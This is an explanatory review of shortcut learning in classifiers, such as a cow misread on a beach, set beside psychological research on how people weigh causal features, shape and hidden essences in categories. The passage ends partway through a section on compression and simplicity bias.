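# Shortcut learning and texture bias: which features of a concept classifiers keep and which they drop

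## Classifiers, shortcuts and the unstated parts of a concept

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into categories, for example photographs by the animal they show, or pairs of sentences by whether one implies the other. Most classifiers learn their categories from labelled examples, without a written definition. They can learn to rely on features that merely accompany a category in those examples, such as the grass under a cow. Researchers call this shortcut learning. One well-studied form in image classifiers is texture bias, in which the model relies on surface pattern where people rely on shape.

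The usual illustration of shortcut learning is a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed the labels that Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, gave to three photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, Clarifai returned "cow" and "pasture", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". It labelled a third photograph, also by the water, "mammal" but not "cow".

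Three photographs and one service are only an illustration, and later accounts have added to it. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) says that Beery and colleagues trained a network to tell cows from camels and saw it fail on beaches, but they trained no such network. The cow and camel example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), where Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues presented it as a thought experiment.

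Beery and colleagues ran their experiment on images from camera traps, which fire when an animal's heat or movement triggers them. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. They used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, trained a network on ten of the locations, and tested it on other days at those ten and at nine new locations. With empty frames removed, the network misclassified 19% of images at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each image to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%. The rate at new locations was still more than double, so scenery outside the box explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change from place to place.

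Networks newer than those of 2018 still have this problem. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared photographs that show an object with things it usually appears with (a skateboard with a person) and photographs that show it with things it rarely appears with (a skateboard with a cat). Across five families of modern vision model, scores were 5 to 11 percentage points lower on the unusual combinations. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and it was wider for OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned images, than for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million. Because two sets of real photographs differ in many ways, Gairola and colleagues also generated artificial scenes and showed some of them to people. These raters named the main object in 98% of scenes where it appeared alone and in 97% of scenes where it appeared with things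 that never accompany it in the training photographs. A standard network's score fell from 98% to 67%. These tests vary the objects around the main object more than the ground beneath it, so they are a close analogy to the cow example rather than a direct test of it.

### Training from labels

Supervised training, the standard way to build a classifier, starts from a collection of inputs x, each with a label y. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as a search. The designer chooses a family of functions, for instance everything that a network of a certain design can compute as its internal weights vary. Training looks in that family for a function f with a low expected loss,

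R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label, and the average runs over the distribution P from which the examples come. In practice training lowers the average loss on the examples at hand. The designer then checks f on further examples, held back at random from the same collection. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed with the training set, or i.i.d. for short.

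A good score on the held-back examples supports a prediction about future examples from P, but it gives little information about which features f relies on. For example, one rule for "cow" might respond to the animal's shape and another to green ground. If the rules give the same answer on 99 of every 100 photographs from some source, their accuracies on that source can differ by at most one percentage point. If they always agree there, testing on more photographs from that source won't distinguish them. A photograph of a cow on sand would, because only the shape rule would label it "cow".

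D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many models that score about equally well on data held back from training. They trained models for photographs, medical images, text and health records several times each, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. The copies scored about the same on held-back data, but their scores varied on stress tests, which probe a particular weakness. The same training procedure had therefore produced networks with different shortcuts.

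Classifiers can learn shortcuts when several rules fit the training data equally well. They can also learn them when a cue carries extra information in the training data, so that the most accurate rule for that source has to include it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have based that judgment partly on facts the photograph does not show, and a classifier that ignored the ink would have scored worse. Cows are mostly an example of the first problem. A clear photograph of a cow shows enough of the animal to settle the label, so a rule that ignores the grass can be just as accurate, but ordinary training does not guarantee that the classifier will learn that rule.

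Both kinds of rule fail under a distribution shift, which occurs when a model is trained on data from one distribution, P, and then used on data from a different distribution, P′. Examples include the change from pastures to beaches and the change to a new camera trap.

### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions. A decision rule here is any assignment of categories to inputs. They sort these rules into four nested sets, from largest to smallest. The first contains every possible rule, including useless ones. The second contains the rules that fit the training data, some of which overfit, meaning that they fail on new examples from the same source. The third contains the rules that also pass an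 i.i.d. test, and the fourth contains those that also keep working as people intend when the data shift. Shortcuts are in the third set but not the fourth.

Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are at the top right or bottom left and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. Labeling every picture that contains a white pixel "star" would fail, because both shapes contain white pixels. At least three rules work on both the training pictures and the i.i.d. test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and category. The network's design contributed to this, since a convolutional network, which applies the same filters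 at every position, could not have used location.

Nothing in the star and moon pictures marks shape as the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have firm expectations about it. Their definition depends on somebody's intention and on the choice of shifted test. For example, a rule that counts white pixels would still work if the shapes moved, but would fail if their size changed. Arjovsky and colleagues rely on a different expectation, calling a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still lacks a single formal definition, as some work defines shortcuts by how a feature generalises and other work by how easily adversarial changes (small changes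 to the input made to mislead the model) can exploit it.

### What the label leaves out

A person who labels a photograph "cow" does not add that the animal would still be a cow on sand or in a boat. An implicit default is a feature that people take for granted as part of a concept without stating it. Here, the default is that the animal's body determines whether it is a cow, wherever it stands. A classifier applies the concept using a learned specification, a rule acquired from examples or human judgments rather than from a written definition. If every cow in the examples stands on grass, the learned specification can depart from the default without causing a single training error.

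*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examined the image captions from which vision-language models learn categories. People who write captions systematically leave out certain kinds of information, and models trained on those captions do poorly at reasoning that needs it. The omissions follow from ordinary habits of communication, so collecting more captions of the same kind does not supply the missing information. Giving the caption writers different instructions did bring some of it in.

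Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about what a person's concept of a cow contains. In the classical view, it is a definition, a set of conditions that all cows and only cows meet. In prototype theory, it is a set of properties that cows typically have, and an animal counts as a cow if it has enough of them. In exemplar theory, it is a set of remembered cows with which people compare a new animal. Theory-based accounts add beliefs about what makes an animal a cow. The evidence for these accounts comes from cases where appearance and origin conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) reports that most people, including children, say a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a gradual acceptance that prototypes, exemplars and theories all play a role, and that people draw on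 different ones on different occasions. The pasture where cows are usually seen could well be part of a prototype of a cow, or of most remembered cows. It would have little place in a theory of what makes an animal a cow, which emphasizes causally central features, the ones people believe produce the others.

### Used, encoded or absent

A classifier that fails on the beach photograph may have detected the animal's shape but given more weight to the water, or it may not have detected the shape at all. The failure alone does not show which happened, and the two defects call for different remedies.

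A classifier uses a feature if its answers depend on that feature. The direct check is to change only that feature and see whether the answer changes, for example by replacing a cow on a beach with a camel. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation. Accuracy on a shifted test set, or on one subgroup of the data, can also expose a bad rule, but an average doesn't show which feature is responsible. Whether a classifier uses a feature can also depend on which other features compete with it. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, networks that do badly when bird and background disagree do well when the background is replaced with plain grey.

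A feature is encoded but not used if an observer can read it from the network's internal activity but the network's answers don't depend on it. Researchers usually test whether a feature is encoded by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from this activity. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, built pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half. In training, the digit and the garment always went together, so either one predicted the label. The network relied on the digit. On test pictures that mixed the pairs, its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of digit and garment where it did worst, was 0%. Yet a probe they trained on balanced pictures recovered the garment from the same network with high accuracy.

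A successful probe alone does not show that a network uses the feature it detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, points out that later layers may never use the information a probe finds, and that the probe may have detected a correlate, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether features were used by intervening on a language model's internal features. Many of the features that a probe gave weight to acted as readouts and did not drive the model's behaviour.

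Probes can err in the other direction too. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count simple shapes and then swapped parts of its internal activity between images with different counts. In the final layers, a probe could read the count at an object's position with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping the activity there didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe read the count poorly, but the swap flipped the answer.

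A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent, meaning neither used nor recoverable by any reasonable means. Stronger evidence combines failed probes at several layers with interventions that have no effect, and includes a comparison with an untrained network, because even random weights preserve a good deal of information about the input. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, could decode colour, shape and texture from the upper layers of untrained networks. When they trained networks on images where colour and shape predicted the label equally well, colour became almost perfectly decodable, while shape became harder to decode from some layers than it had been before training. Features unrelated to the label also became harder to decode, though probes still did better than chance.

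Kirichenko and colleagues got nearly the same result with a different method, using their stacked pictures. When the bottom half showed cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart than coats and dresses, and the two halves matched perfectly in training, their probe no longer recovered the vehicle with high accuracy. Accuracy was high again when about one training picture in a hundred broke the match.

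## What people treat as central to a category

To measure how much a feature matters to a category, psychologists describe a thing that has all of the category's usual features except that one and ask people how likely it is to belong. They then compare the ratings for different missing features. Most of these experiments use invented categories, because people already know a great deal about real ones such as birds and chairs. The researchers choose the invented category's features and the causal links between them.

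### The causal status effect

When one feature of a category causes others, people tend to give the cause more weight than its effects. Psychologists call this the causal status effect. In *Causal status effect in children's categorization*, Ahn, Gelman and colleagues (2000) taught adults and children aged seven to nine about new animals in which one feature caused two others. Participants then chose which of two other animals was more likely to be the same kind. One had the cause and one effect, and the other had both effects but lacked the cause. Each had two of the three features, so someone who only counted matches would have had no preference. Both adults and children preferred the animal with the cause.

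Marsh and Ahn (2006), in *The Role of Causal Status versus Inter-Feature Links in Feature Weighting*, ran a similar test with one cause and three effects. In one trial, a student reads that Kehoe ants, an invented species, tend to have blood very high in iron sulfate, an overactive immune system, very thick blood and a habit of building nests quickly, and that the iron sulfate causes the other three. The student then judges whether an ant with blood very low in iron sulfate but with the other three features is a Kehoe ant. Across all the invented categories, examples with all four features received an average rating of 87.6. Examples missing one of the effects averaged between 59 and 65, and those missing the cause averaged 45.9.

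The features can also form a chain. In an earlier experiment, participants learned that animals called Roobans eat sweet fruits, which tends to give them sticky feet, which tend to let them climb trees. They judged an animal that did not eat sweet fruits least likely to be a Rooban, and one that did not climb trees most likely. Ahn and co-authors, who report these ratings in *Causal status as a determinant of feature centrality* (2000), also found the causal status effect when people judged how good an example something was and when they sorted items freely, but it was weaker when people judged similarity. In *Dissociation Between Categorization And Similarity Judgment*, Ahn and Dennis found the same difference between categorization and similarity judgments, which suggests that people do more than measure resemblance when they decide what something is.

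The greater weight people give to causes depends on their knowing that the cause is absent. Ahn and Lassaline (1995), in *Causal Structure in Categorization*, described fictitious diseases with three symptoms each, linked in a causal chain, and asked students how likely a patient was to have the disease. The average answer was 63% for a patient who definitely lacked the last symptom in the chain and 46.6% for one who definitely lacked the first. Other students were told only that nobody had information about one of the symptoms, and whether that symptom was a cause or an effect made no reliable difference to their answers. Ahn and Lassaline suggest that these students inferred the missing symptom from the other two. Everyday recognition is often like this, since a person who sees a cow across a field has no information about most of the causes that made it a cow.

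### Coherence

Bob Rehder, a psychologist at New York University, argued that people also judge whether an object's features fit together. If people know that one feature of an animal causes another, an animal with both features or neither fits that knowledge, while an animal with only one does not. The coherence effect is people's preference for combinations that fit the causal links they know.

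Researchers separate the two effects with a regression, which finds the numbers that best reproduce a participant's ratings:

rating = b₀ + Σ bᵢfᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ

Here fᵢ is +1 if the object has feature i and −1 if it lacks it. The weight bᵢ measures how much the feature matters on its own. The product fᵢfⱼ is +1 when two features are both present or both absent and −1 otherwise, so a positive weight bᵢⱼ on this product indicates a preference for coherent pairs. Rehder and Kim (2008), in *The Role of Coherence in Causal-Based Categorization*, summarise a 2003 experiment on an invented type of star with four features in a causal chain. The first feature had a weight of 9.6, so ratings were about 19 points higher when it was present than when it was absent. The second had a weight of 6.2, and the third and fourth had nearly the same weight. Participants therefore gave extra weight to the first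 cause but did not rank the rest by their place in the chain. The weights for coherent pairs were also positive.

Marsh and Ahn objected that coherence cannot be the main thing people look for. A chihuahua, which has no wings and doesn't fly, fits the belief that wings enable flight better than a penguin does, but nobody thinks it is a better bird. They attributed Rehder's results to the wording of his materials, which described an ant without the special features as having "normal" blood and a "normal" immune system. Participants may have taken this to mean normal for Kehoe ants. With the original wording and a causal chain, examples that lacked all four features averaged a rating of 71.0. When Marsh and Ahn told participants which features were typical and replaced "normal" with opposites such as "thin blood", the rating fell to 7.1 and a nearly complete causal status effect appeared.

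Rehder and Kim replied that this comparison changed both the word "normal" and the information about which features were typical. They told 72 students which features were typical and varied only the wording. Using opposites instead of "normal" more than doubled the coherence effect and removed the causal status effect, the reverse of what Marsh and Ahn had predicted. Rehder and Kim also reanalysed the ratings from Marsh and Ahn's reworded version and found that coherence accounted for 56% of the variation that causal links added beyond a simple count of typical features. That share excludes the effect of the count itself, which clearly mattered, because examples with none of the features still received the lowest ratings.

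Mayrhofer and Rothe, in *Causal Status meets Coherence*, proposed a way to reconcile the results. They kept the causal story about the ants the same and varied which features participants believed to be typical. When the story linked typical features, the cause mattered about twice as much as each effect. When it linked unusual features, it explained why an ant might have them, and participants gave an ant with all four unusual features 9.6 out of 10. On this account, people accept an example when they can explain its features, and the causal status and coherence effects come from explaining different things.

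Nearly all of this evidence comes from written descriptions. Marchant, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Categorizing perceived causal events*, instead showed people a video of one block striking another and knocking it off a surface. People who had seen only this event gave their lowest ratings to a video in which nothing moved, even though the absence of both cause and effect is coherent. People who had also seen the motionless video during training rated it about as highly as the videos that broke the causal link. A single observed example did not produce the coherence effect, so results from written causal stories may not apply to categories that people learn by looking.

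### How strong the link is, and how many causes there are

Rehder's generative model makes the idea of coherence exact. In this model, an object is a good member of a category if the category's causal links would be likely to produce it. Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023), in *A Context-Dependent Bayesian Account for Causal-Based Categorization*, work through the case of one cause, A, and one effect, B. Let c be the probability that a member has A, m the strength with which A produces B, and b the probability of B when A is absent. With c = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the model gives these likelihoods:

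| Object has | Formula | Certain link (m = 1) | Weaker link (m = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | c(m + b − mb) | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| A only | c(1 − m)(1 − b) | 0 | 0.22 |
| B only | (1 − c)b | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| neither | (1 − c)(1 − b) | 0.14 | 0.14 |

When a cause always produces its effect, an object with the cause but not the effect is impossible, so lacking the effect counts against membership more than lacking the cause does. When the cause sometimes fails to produce its effect, an object that lacks only the effect becomes a better member than one that lacks only the cause. The causal status effect, the tendency to give causes more weight than their effects, should therefore weaken as links get stronger. *Causal status and coherence in causal-based categorization* (2010) reports this pattern. In *The Development of Causal Categorization*, adults relied mainly on coherence when links were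 certain and also gave extra weight to causes when links were only probable. Children relied mainly on coherence in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the preference for causes that Ahn, Gelman and colleagues found in children aged seven to nine.

The table also brings back the chihuahua, because an object with neither feature scores higher than one with B only. Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau answer this with Bayes' rule:

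P(category | features) = P(features | category) × P(category) / P(features)

The table gives only the first term on the right. The denominator is large for combinations that are common everywhere, such as having neither wings nor flight. In an experiment with 24 people, those who judged how expected an object with neither feature was, given the causal link, rated it 4.83 out of 7. Those who judged whether it belonged to the category rated it 3.08. People therefore seem to consider both how well the features fit together and how well they distinguish the category.

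An effect can also gain weight by having several causes. Marsh and Ahn used their own reworded materials to test categories in which three features each caused a fourth. Examples without the shared effect received an average rating of 60.3, and those without one of the three causes received between 59.6 and 67.9, so the causes had no clear advantage. A feature with three possible causes is likely to be common among a category's members, and people who lack other information may give it weight for that reason.

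### Explaining a feature by its function

In *Explanation and categorization*, Lombrozo (2009) tested whether the causal status effect depends on how people explain a feature. She told students about a flower called a holing, which typically has brom compounds in its stem. These compounds usually make it bend over as it grows, which lets its pollen brush against the fur of field mice and spread. The students explained why holings bend over, then estimated how likely each of two flowers was to be a holing. One bent over but had no brom compounds, and the other had brom compounds but did not bend over.

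Some students explained the bending by the brom compounds alone, and on average they rated the flower with those compounds 14 percentage points more likely to be a holing. Others mentioned the spread of pollen, and they rated the same flower 15 points less likely. The averages cover eight invented categories, half natural kinds and half human-made objects. However, the students chose their own explanations, so those who thought of pollen may already have cared more about the bending.

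In a second experiment, Lombrozo prompted half of the 192 participants to think about what purpose the feature might serve. Participants without the prompt rated the item with the cause 15 points more likely to belong, while those with it rated the two items almost equally, with a difference of one point in favour of the effect. The prompt removed the causal status effect but did not reverse it. The prompt was weaker than the wording in the first experiment because the description no longer stated any function.

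Jameson and Gentner found in *Causal Status and Explanatory Goodness in Categorization* (2008) that the extra weight people give to causes also depends on how well those causes explain the category. They cite an older finding that people consider a straight banana a better example of a banana than a straight boomerang is of a boomerang. Both are normally curved, but the curve helps explain how a boomerang flies and explains little about a banana.

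### Raccoons, skunks and hidden essences

Psychological essentialism is the theory that people believe members of a category share a hidden property, or essence, which makes them what they are and causes their visible features. The theory does not claim that such essences exist. Ahn and co-authors use it to explain the causal status effect. They argue that a missing cause suggests a different essence, while a missing effect may only mean that something prevented it.

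*Causal Status, Coherence, and Essentialized Categories* (Kim and Rehder, 2007) tested how far the effect depends on such a belief. Participants learned about an invented species of shrimp with three features. All members of the species, and no other shrimp, had high amounts of one neurotransmitter, which served as the essence. One group learned that the essence caused the first feature, which caused the second, which caused the third, and for them the features' importance declined along the chain. A second group learned the same chain without the link from the essence, and gave the features no more weight than a group that had learned of no causal links. Kim and Rehder also showed the features in a random order on the screen, and they suspect that earlier experiments found the effect partly because they listed causes first. Marsh and Ahn had found the effect without mentioning an essence,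 so the researchers still disagree about whether people need to be told of one.

The developmental psychologist Frank Keil studied essences using stories about surgery, which he published in 1989. JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences*, a teaching guide to the method, describes a raccoon that doctors alter until it resembles a skunk in every way, with black fur, a white stripe and implanted glands that make it smell. Keil asked children whether the animal was now a raccoon or a skunk. Younger children often said it was a skunk, while older children said it was still a raccoon. Children of all ages accepted that human-made objects could change category. In JoVE's version of one of these stories, the doctors remove a coffeepot's handle and spout, cut a window in it and fill it with bird food.

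The older children, then, treated a raccoon's appearance as good but not conclusive evidence of what it was. None of them had to learn a rule that surgery leaves an animal's species unchanged, so the belief is a clear case of an implicit default. The stories do not show what the children used instead of appearance. They may have believed in a hidden essence, or reasoned from the animal's birth and parents. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2000 that such results can be explained if people believe only that something about being a raccoon causes the usual features, without believing in a single essence behind them.

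### The shape bias in children's word learning

Children learning new names for objects often rely on shape, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias. In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988), Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar object, gave it an invented name, and asked which other objects had the same name. Both groups tended to extend the name to objects of the same shape, even when size or material differed. The preference was weaker when the researchers asked about likeness without using a name. Adults show a related preference for shape when they name images that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

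Researchers disagree about why children attend to shape. Smith and colleagues argue that children learn to do so because many of their first nouns name things of similar shape. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002), they spent several weeks teaching toddlers names for categories organised by shape. The toddlers began to extend other new names by shape, and they learned more object names outside the laboratory than untrained toddlers did. On this account, children can learn to attend to shape from experience that it goes with names, without any belief about why it matters.

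Paul Bloom and others hold that children use shape as a sign of what kind of thing an object is. In *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?* (2003), Gil Diesendruck and Bloom found that children chose by shape even when they were asked for an object of the same kind and heard no new name. In *Shape and Representational Status in Children's Early Naming* (1998), Susan Gelman and Karen Ebeling showed children pictures that roughly resembled familiar things, and said either that someone had made the picture on purpose or that it was an accident, such as spilled paint. Children were more likely to name the picture after the thing it resembled when told it was deliberate. The shape was the same in both cases, so shape alone cannot explain the difference.

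The training study and the picture study are compatible, because a child could learn from early nouns that shape is a useful guide and still set it aside when other evidence about kind is available. *To Be or Not to Be* (2026) describes young children who use shape to categorise human-made objects, but who matched a test picture to a bird because of its label, even though it looked more like a bat.

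### Two meanings of "causal", and shape as an effect

In these experiments, a causal feature is one that people believe produces other features of the category. Machine-learning researchers often use "causal" for a feature that stays tied to the label when the setting changes, which is closer to what they also call a core feature. Arjovsky and colleagues, for example, look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment.

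The two meanings of "causal" can pick out different features. A cow's outline in a photograph results from its body, which its genes shape, but the outline produces almost none of the cow's other features, so it has low causal status in the psychologists' sense. But the person who labels the photograph uses the outline to identify the cow, whether it is on a pasture or a beach. The outline therefore continues to predict the label when the background changes, and a machine-learning researcher might well call it causal. Conversely, eating sweet fruits is the most causally central feature of a Rooban, but diet would no longer identify Roobans in a zoo that fed them pellets.

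The shape of most animals and plants is an effect of what they are. Effects can still be good evidence, and Ahn and co-authors found that people use them to infer unknown causes. A classifier can use the same evidence without representing the cause. Given a photograph of Keil's altered raccoon, a classifier that relied entirely on visible shape and markings would label it a skunk. A person who had seen only the photograph would probably do the same, because the children who answered "raccoon" had heard about the operation. In human-made objects, shape is sometimes a cause, as when a boomerang's curve helps it fly. With animals, though, a test that sets shape against texture compares two effects of the animal's biology, and a classifier that relies on shape may still have learned nothing about ancestry, growth or what is inside.

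## Theory: why training favours some predictive cues over others

A person who knows how a category's features cause one another can use that knowledge to decide which of them matter, but a network in training has only examples and labels. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights that lower the loss. Although the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the labels, the network often ends up relying on a less reliable cue even when the training data contain a better one.

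### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial datasets to separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label in the training data) from its availability (how easily a model can extract and use it).

Each example starts from two hidden numbers, z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Both tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other, and a feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign gives the right label. Hermann and colleagues then turned the two numbers into a list of 100 numbers, x, which is all the network receives:

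x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random unit vectors, and α_s and α_c are amplification factors. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without making it more predictive of the label.

Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable, because it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. With the experiment's correlation between the two features, the best possible classifier gives a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 about two and a half times as much weight as a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how closely the answers of both a network and the best classifier followed each feature across a grid of 900 test points. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's.

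When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. They still relied too much on the shortcut when its predictivity was only 0.85 but it was amplified 64 times relative to the core feature. On the same data, deeper networks were more biased toward the amplified feature. Linear networks, in which every layer only computes weighted sums, had almost no bias. Adding one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, was enough to produce it.

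Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when that colour was the less predictive feature. Size could therefore help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

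A mathematical result supports the difference between linear and ReLU networks. A very wide network learns in nearly the same way as a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The similarity measure that corresponds to a given network is its neural tangent kernel. Using this kernel, Hermann and colleagues calculated how sensitive a trained network with one hidden layer would be to a small rescaling of each feature. A linear network was equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplification. A ReLU network was more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

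a × μ,

where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, which rises with predictivity. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 1.04, so by this formula the shortcut takes over once its amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the core feature. The theorem says little about how large the preference is. It relies on an approximation to the kernel, and the two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onwards.

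Linear networks also had an advantage in these tests, because the best classifier was itself linear. They can still rely on shortcuts when the training data favour them. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied data that form clusters, where most examples belong to clusters that share a shortcut. If the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, the best linear fit gives a cluster's direction the weight

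w = π / (v + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average scatter within clusters. With v = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With v = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The large clusters dominate only when the examples are scattered, as they are in real data. Lim and colleagues showed that this can persist even with a training method designed to limit shortcut learning.

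Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, found another way that linear models learn shortcuts. In their model, the label depends only on the core feature, which is correlated with a background feature. On average, ordinary linear regression does not learn to rely on the background, but ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squares of the weights, does. If two cues are almost identical, putting a weight of 1 on one cue gives a penalty of 1, while putting ½ on each gives a penalty of only ½, so ridge regression tends to spread the weight over both. Bombari and Mondelli proved that a wide network with fixed random hidden units behaves like ridge regression even without an added penalty. This may partly explain why nonlinear networks learn shortcuts that ordinary linear regression avoids.

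### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be highly available because the rule that uses it is simple. Training tends to find simple rules, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature alone allows. In the paper's example of telling white swans from bears, a rule based on colour is simple and fails only for polar bears, while a rule based on shape is more complex but almost never fails.

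Shah and colleagues' main experiment used artificial data with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. One feature was simple, in that a single threshold separated the two classes. The other 49 were more complex. The classes alternated in five bands along each of them, so a rule needed four thresholds. After training networks on this data, the researchers shuffled the values of some features across the examples, which breaks their link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they could learn the complex features.

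In another version, the simple feature determined the label for only 90% of examples, so a network that relied on it and guessed on the rest would be right 95% of the time. The complex features still predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway and scored about 95% on new examples. Yet they classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly, so they must have memorised many of the examples whose label the simple feature did not determine.

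Shah and colleagues got the same result with pictures of a handwritten digit stacked above a car or a truck, similar to those Kirichenko and colleagues used later. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. Averaging the answers of several networks did not help, because every network relied on the same simple feature.

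All these datasets are at least partly artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the lack of a general and rigorous definition of a feature. With ordinary photographs, nobody can count the straight pieces needed to separate cows from camels by shape, so it is hard to check whether the shortcuts found in real datasets are the simplest features by this measure.

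### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is one explanation of why a network can stop learning cues after the first adequate one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki et al., 2018) introduced the term for a process in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba et al., 2020) developed the idea into a general account of networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

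Suppose the label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the network's output f is positive when it predicts "cow". The loss on one photograph is

log(1 + e^(−yf)),

and the strength with which that photograph pushes the output towards the right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(yf)).

At the start of training, f is about 0 and a photograph of a cow on grass pushes on the weights with a strength of 0.5. If the network quickly learns to respond to grass, the grass alone may raise f to 5. The push is then 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. The photograph still shows the cow's shape, but it now has very little effect on the weights that could learn to detect that shape.

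Pezeshki and colleagues say one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network when two features of unequal strength occur together in the training examples. Hermann and colleagues point out that strength in this theory combines predictivity and availability, so the proof does not show how much each contributes.

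Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the effect by training a small network, with 500 hidden units, to separate two sets of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the sets, the network used both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap that made horizontal position enough to separate the sets. The network now ignored vertical position, even though using both would have kept the boundary further from the points. Longer training and several standard methods against overfitting did not change this.

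Which feature a network learns first depends partly on how often the shortcut agrees with the label. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show that a wide network learns the background before the object if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c,

where α is the share of training examples in which the background agrees with the label, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the background and the object. If they agree in 95% of examples, the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the object. If they agree in 75%, it needs to be more than twice as strong. Fazla and Hashemi do not say how to measure strength, so the condition cannot predict what a network will learn from a given set of photographs. They did find that a network trained on the Waterbirds pictures learned to respond to the background much sooner than to the bird.

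### How much data a better rule needs

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain how the preferred feature changes with the amount of training data. They treat learning as a problem of sending a short message. Imagine a sender who has N labelled images and a receiver who has the same images without labels. The sender first describes a rule p for predicting the labels, which takes L(p) bits. The sender then transmits whatever the receiver still needs to recover the exact labels, and this takes fewer bits if the rule predicts well. Some of that cost comes from randomness in the labels and is the same for every rule. Leaving it out, the best rule is the one with the smallest value of

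L(p) + N · KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits per image that the sender needs because the rule's predicted probabilities differ from the true ones.

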